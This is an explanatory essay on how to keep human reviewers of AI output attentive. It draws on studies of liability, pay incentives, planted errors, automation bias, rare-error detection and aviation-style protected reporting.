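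Reviewers can also check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance that an error is still unfound shrinks steadily with time. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to sort out if it gets through. A reviewer who has to spend all of this time personally and knows the AI's error rate will let an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 20% or 2% of them wrong. So until the AI's own error rate drops below that level, a better system saves the reviewer time without making the finished work more accurate.

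That result depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is misinformed, using an AI system as the reviewer. When he told it the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really had, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers might behave differently.

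### Paying for vigilance

An employer who rewards care instead of punishing carelessness has the same problem. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call it the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer the AI's errors, the more an employer must pay to keep people looking for them, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A firm might rationally accept occasional failures, delay using the AI, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. The paradox is milder if the AI is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because reviewers then know where to look.

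Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. When the AI is rarely wrong, a worker who approves everything unread still collects nearly all of any bonus for accuracy. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. Other pay schemes can slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

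One proposed remedy is for the employer to plant errors in a small share of the items and pay a bonus for each planted error the worker corrects. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, no matter how good the AI becomes.

Planted errors would work with penalties too. Suppose the employer in the first example plants errors in 2% of items and always notices when the reviewer misses one. A $1,250 penalty is now enough to justify the $25 check, even if the AI itself is almost never wrong. Airports already do something like this, using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

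The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes. Yin and his colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made. Someone also has to remove every planted error the reviewer misses, which is especially important if the item is a prescription.

### Whether the developer or the operator should pay

The checking condition treats the AI's error rate as fixed, but the developer can change it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine who should be liable when an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer (the "operator"), relies on a false AI output and a third party is harmed.

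The operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option is worth more if conditions are right but does serious harm if they are not. The AI advises on whether conditions are right. Some of its advice is based on sound information and is always correct, while the rest is hallucinated and no more accurate than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations and never flags sound advice by mistake. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but customers cannot see how much it has spent.

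If the operator is liable, the operator bears the full cost of any harm and so checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but an operator who follows the AI's advice pays no damages. The operator then has a reason to check only if they care about their reputation or the victim.

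Operator liability can therefore be better overall only if it leads operators to check. If they would not check even when liable, it loses the developer's investment with no benefit.

In the paper's numerical example, conditions are wrong 30% of the time and a check exposes 80% of hallucinations. Solving it gives roughly these ranges.

| Advice based on sound information, before any investment | What a liable operator does | Better rule |
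|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Does not use the AI | Neither, since nobody uses it |
| 14% to 65% | Checks favourable advice | Operator liability |
| 65% to 89% | Checks favourable advice | Developer liability |
| Above 89% | Follows the advice unchecked | Developer liability |

In the third row, operator liability does make operators check, but the developer's investment is worth more than the checks. The best rule therefore changes as the technology improves, so a law that suits today's AI may no longer fit in a few years.

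Two of the results are less intuitive. A better basic technology can make everyone worse off, because operators may stop checking when checking is still worthwhile. Better reviewers can also lead the developer to invest too little in accuracy. If operators catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if they caught none.

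De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which operators are not liable if they can prove that they checked. This further narrows the case for always holding the operator liable. But some operators would then check only to shift the blame, and a court would need good evidence of what they had done.

The model's most important assumption is that customers cannot see the developer's investment. If they could see how accurate the AI was, they would pay more for a more accurate one, and operator liability would then give both sides the right incentives in the model. Publishing error rates from independent tests could therefore partly replace developer liability. The model also assumes that whoever is liable pays for all the harm, but many injured people never bring a claim.

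### Early experiments on accountability

The theory assumes that a stronger motive produces more checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. The researchers told some of them they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for their speed or how well they tracked a target did not improve in the same way.

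In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their errors. They may already have felt about as accountable as an experimenter could make them, since mistakes in their normal work can kill people. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may mean only that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

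Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know before deciding that they will have to explain their decision process to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. Most sanctions in courts and hospitals do not fit this description because they begin with a bad outcome. Asking a radiologist to explain a random sample of readings, both right and wrong, would fit it better.

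### Effects on effort and accuracy

Recent experiments suggest that making people work harder is easier than making them more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were true. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI fact-checker. Some raters could also earn a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% right. The results below cover sentences the fact-checker was unsure about.

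| Help from the AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence only | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Raters with the bonus took longer over each sentence, but neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. On the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, however, raters without AI help scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that only just reached significance. When raters could see the AI's reasoning and verdict, the bonus did not stop them from accepting its wrong verdicts. This conflicts with an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which higher pay reduced overreliance. Average accuracy was well below 80%, so some raters may have thought they could not earn the bonus.

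In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested direct rewards for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, either accepting the AI's answer for each picture or classifying it themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had classified the picture themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for classifying a picture themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

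| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses made people accept the AI's answer far less often, but overall accuracy barely changed. Some participants admitted to "solving" pictures even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. An employer who rewarded reviewers for overriding the AI, or for spending longer on each item, could expect similar behaviour.

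The last row looks more promising, since a targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven points where human judgement was most useful, but the evidence for the accuracy effects is weaker than it seems. The overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. The paper reports them as highly significant, apparently because its weighting counts each person many times. The fall in reliance on the AI is large enough to be statistically significant under any reasonable test.

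### Feeling responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how software that limits a reviewer's choices affects their sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds per video to pick an action. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

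Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest. They also decided faster and crashed less often in the first nine videos. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to felt responsibility or accuracy. (The paper's abstract says that views of the AI's own responsibility did not change, but its results section reports a significant difference between one option and six.)

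The experiment shows that felt responsibility and good results can move in opposite directions, but not that people review better when they feel less responsible. In the first nine videos the one remaining action was always right, so participants only had to press it. If the AI had left a wrong action, they could have done little except refuse, which people rarely did in any group. A company could get fewer crashes from such a design while its reviewer came to approve whatever the AI chose, and the reviewer would be in a moral crumple zone when the AI chose badly.

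### Rare errors

Motivated reviewers still miss rare errors more often than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the proportion in advance. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more, because the students all leaned towards "healthy" and a vote helps only if each voter is more likely than not to be right.

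None of these people were checking an AI's work, but the problem should carry over to reviewers. If so, improving the AI lowers the catch rate in the formula for the residual error rate, even if the reviewer tries just as hard.

Pay can help reviewers catch rare errors. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) found in *Homo Economicus in Visual Search* that a larger reward for finding rare targets brought detection back up. Practice may be a cheaper remedy. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these images when they got feedback on practice images and half of those were cancerous. Planted errors could therefore help both by giving reviewers a reason to look and by making errors less rare.

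### Too little time

A sanction doesn't give reviewers more time to check the work. In a very small study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal speed and then at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% of scans to about 27%.

Even a more accurate reviewer can miss more errors if the amount of work grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that approves applications. If AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. A penalty based on that number would punish a reviewer who had become more careful. Only the deployer can hire more reviewers or slow the work down.

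### Errors that do not show in the output

Reviewers cannot catch errors that they have no way to see in the output. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers might have done better, but they would have had the same difficulty. In the London case, someone who read only Annie's summary could not have known that it left out the patient's tonsillitis.

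Presenting an AI's work more clearly does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the work of a computer-using AI agent missed small errors with serious effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

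Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. People defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so the threat of blame may help least when reviewers can't find the answer independently.

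### Malpractice liability and patient safety

Researchers have studied for decades whether the threat of being sued prevents harm in medicine, though almost all of the evidence predates AI. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which compared places or periods with stronger and weaker liability.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no link with liability |
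|---|---|---|
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 |
| Outcomes of childbirth | 16 | 9 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 |

(Some studies measured more than one outcome.) The rest found only limited evidence of a link.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared the care of active-duty American soldiers, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with that of their families, who could. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to order more tests and treatment but did little to make patients safer.

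Zabinski and Black reached the opposite conclusion in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). They found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common in five states after those states capped damages for pain and suffering. Such injuries are closer than overall death rates to what negligence law is meant to prevent, so their study should count for more than just one study among many. The safest conclusion is that malpractice liability prevents some harm, but much less than its size and cost would suggest.

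The checking condition may explain this. Localio and colleagues (1991) examined hospital records in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. If the chance of a sanction is 2% instead of 30%, the sanction in the first example has to exceed $62,500 to justify a $25 check, and the doctor's insurer would usually pay that sanction.

### Certain and severe punishment

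In the checking condition, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size, but in practice making punishment more certain seems to work better. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed the research on crime and found much stronger evidence that the risk of being caught deters people than that longer sentences do. People may not know the maximum penalty, and a distant punishment is easy to ignore. Courts have responded to invented citations mostly with heavier sanctions, which is the less promising approach.

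The best field evidence on reviewers comes from Gujarat in India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some factories to a different system. Their auditors were chosen at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors were also paid more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Both improvements came without any large new penalty for auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the repeat measurements contributed.

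Making punishment certain does not always change behavior. Hawaii tried jailing people on probation immediately and briefly for every failed drug test. After a year, 21% had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of a control group. A later trial in four other places found no such benefit. Many of the people on probation had addictions, so a lawyer who can just look up a case may respond better to certain punishment.

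Reviewers are more likely to be held accountable for missed errors if someone looks for those errors before they cause harm. For example, a hospital could re-read a random 5% of scans. Every radiologist would then know that someone would find some of their misses, and a mild consequence such as retraining might be enough to make them more careful.

### Reporting without punishment

The threat of punishment also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the near miss to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

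The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked the space agency NASA to run the system, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source and finds the pilot at fault. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found that he or she committed another violation in the previous five years.

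Fear of punishment can keep many mistakes from being reported. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting aviation staff who reported their mistakes. According to Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. The increase presumably came from a greater willingness to report mistakes rather than from more mistakes.

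A similar scheme would suit people who review AI work, because one developer's software may make the same mistake in hundreds of workplaces. The London summariser could have reported that it was easy to save the wrong version of a record, and Anima Health could have warned every other practice or changed the software. Patients could still receive compensation, because the law can make the organisation pay even if the person who reported the error is protected from discipline.

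Nobody has shown by experiment that protected reporting makes flying safer. Accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved in the same period. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of errors, because people report more when they trust the scheme. In aviation, the person who reports a mistake is often on board and has an obvious interest in preventing the next one, whereas a doctor employed by an insurer has much less reason to report that he denied a valid claim.

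The most serious limit of protected reporting is that reviewers can report only the errors they notice. A pilot usually knows when the aircraft has left its assigned altitude, but a reviewer who approves a false diagnosis believes it is correct. Protected reports would reveal near misses and badly designed software, but an employer would still need random re-checks or planted errors to find out how many mistakes its reviewers missed.
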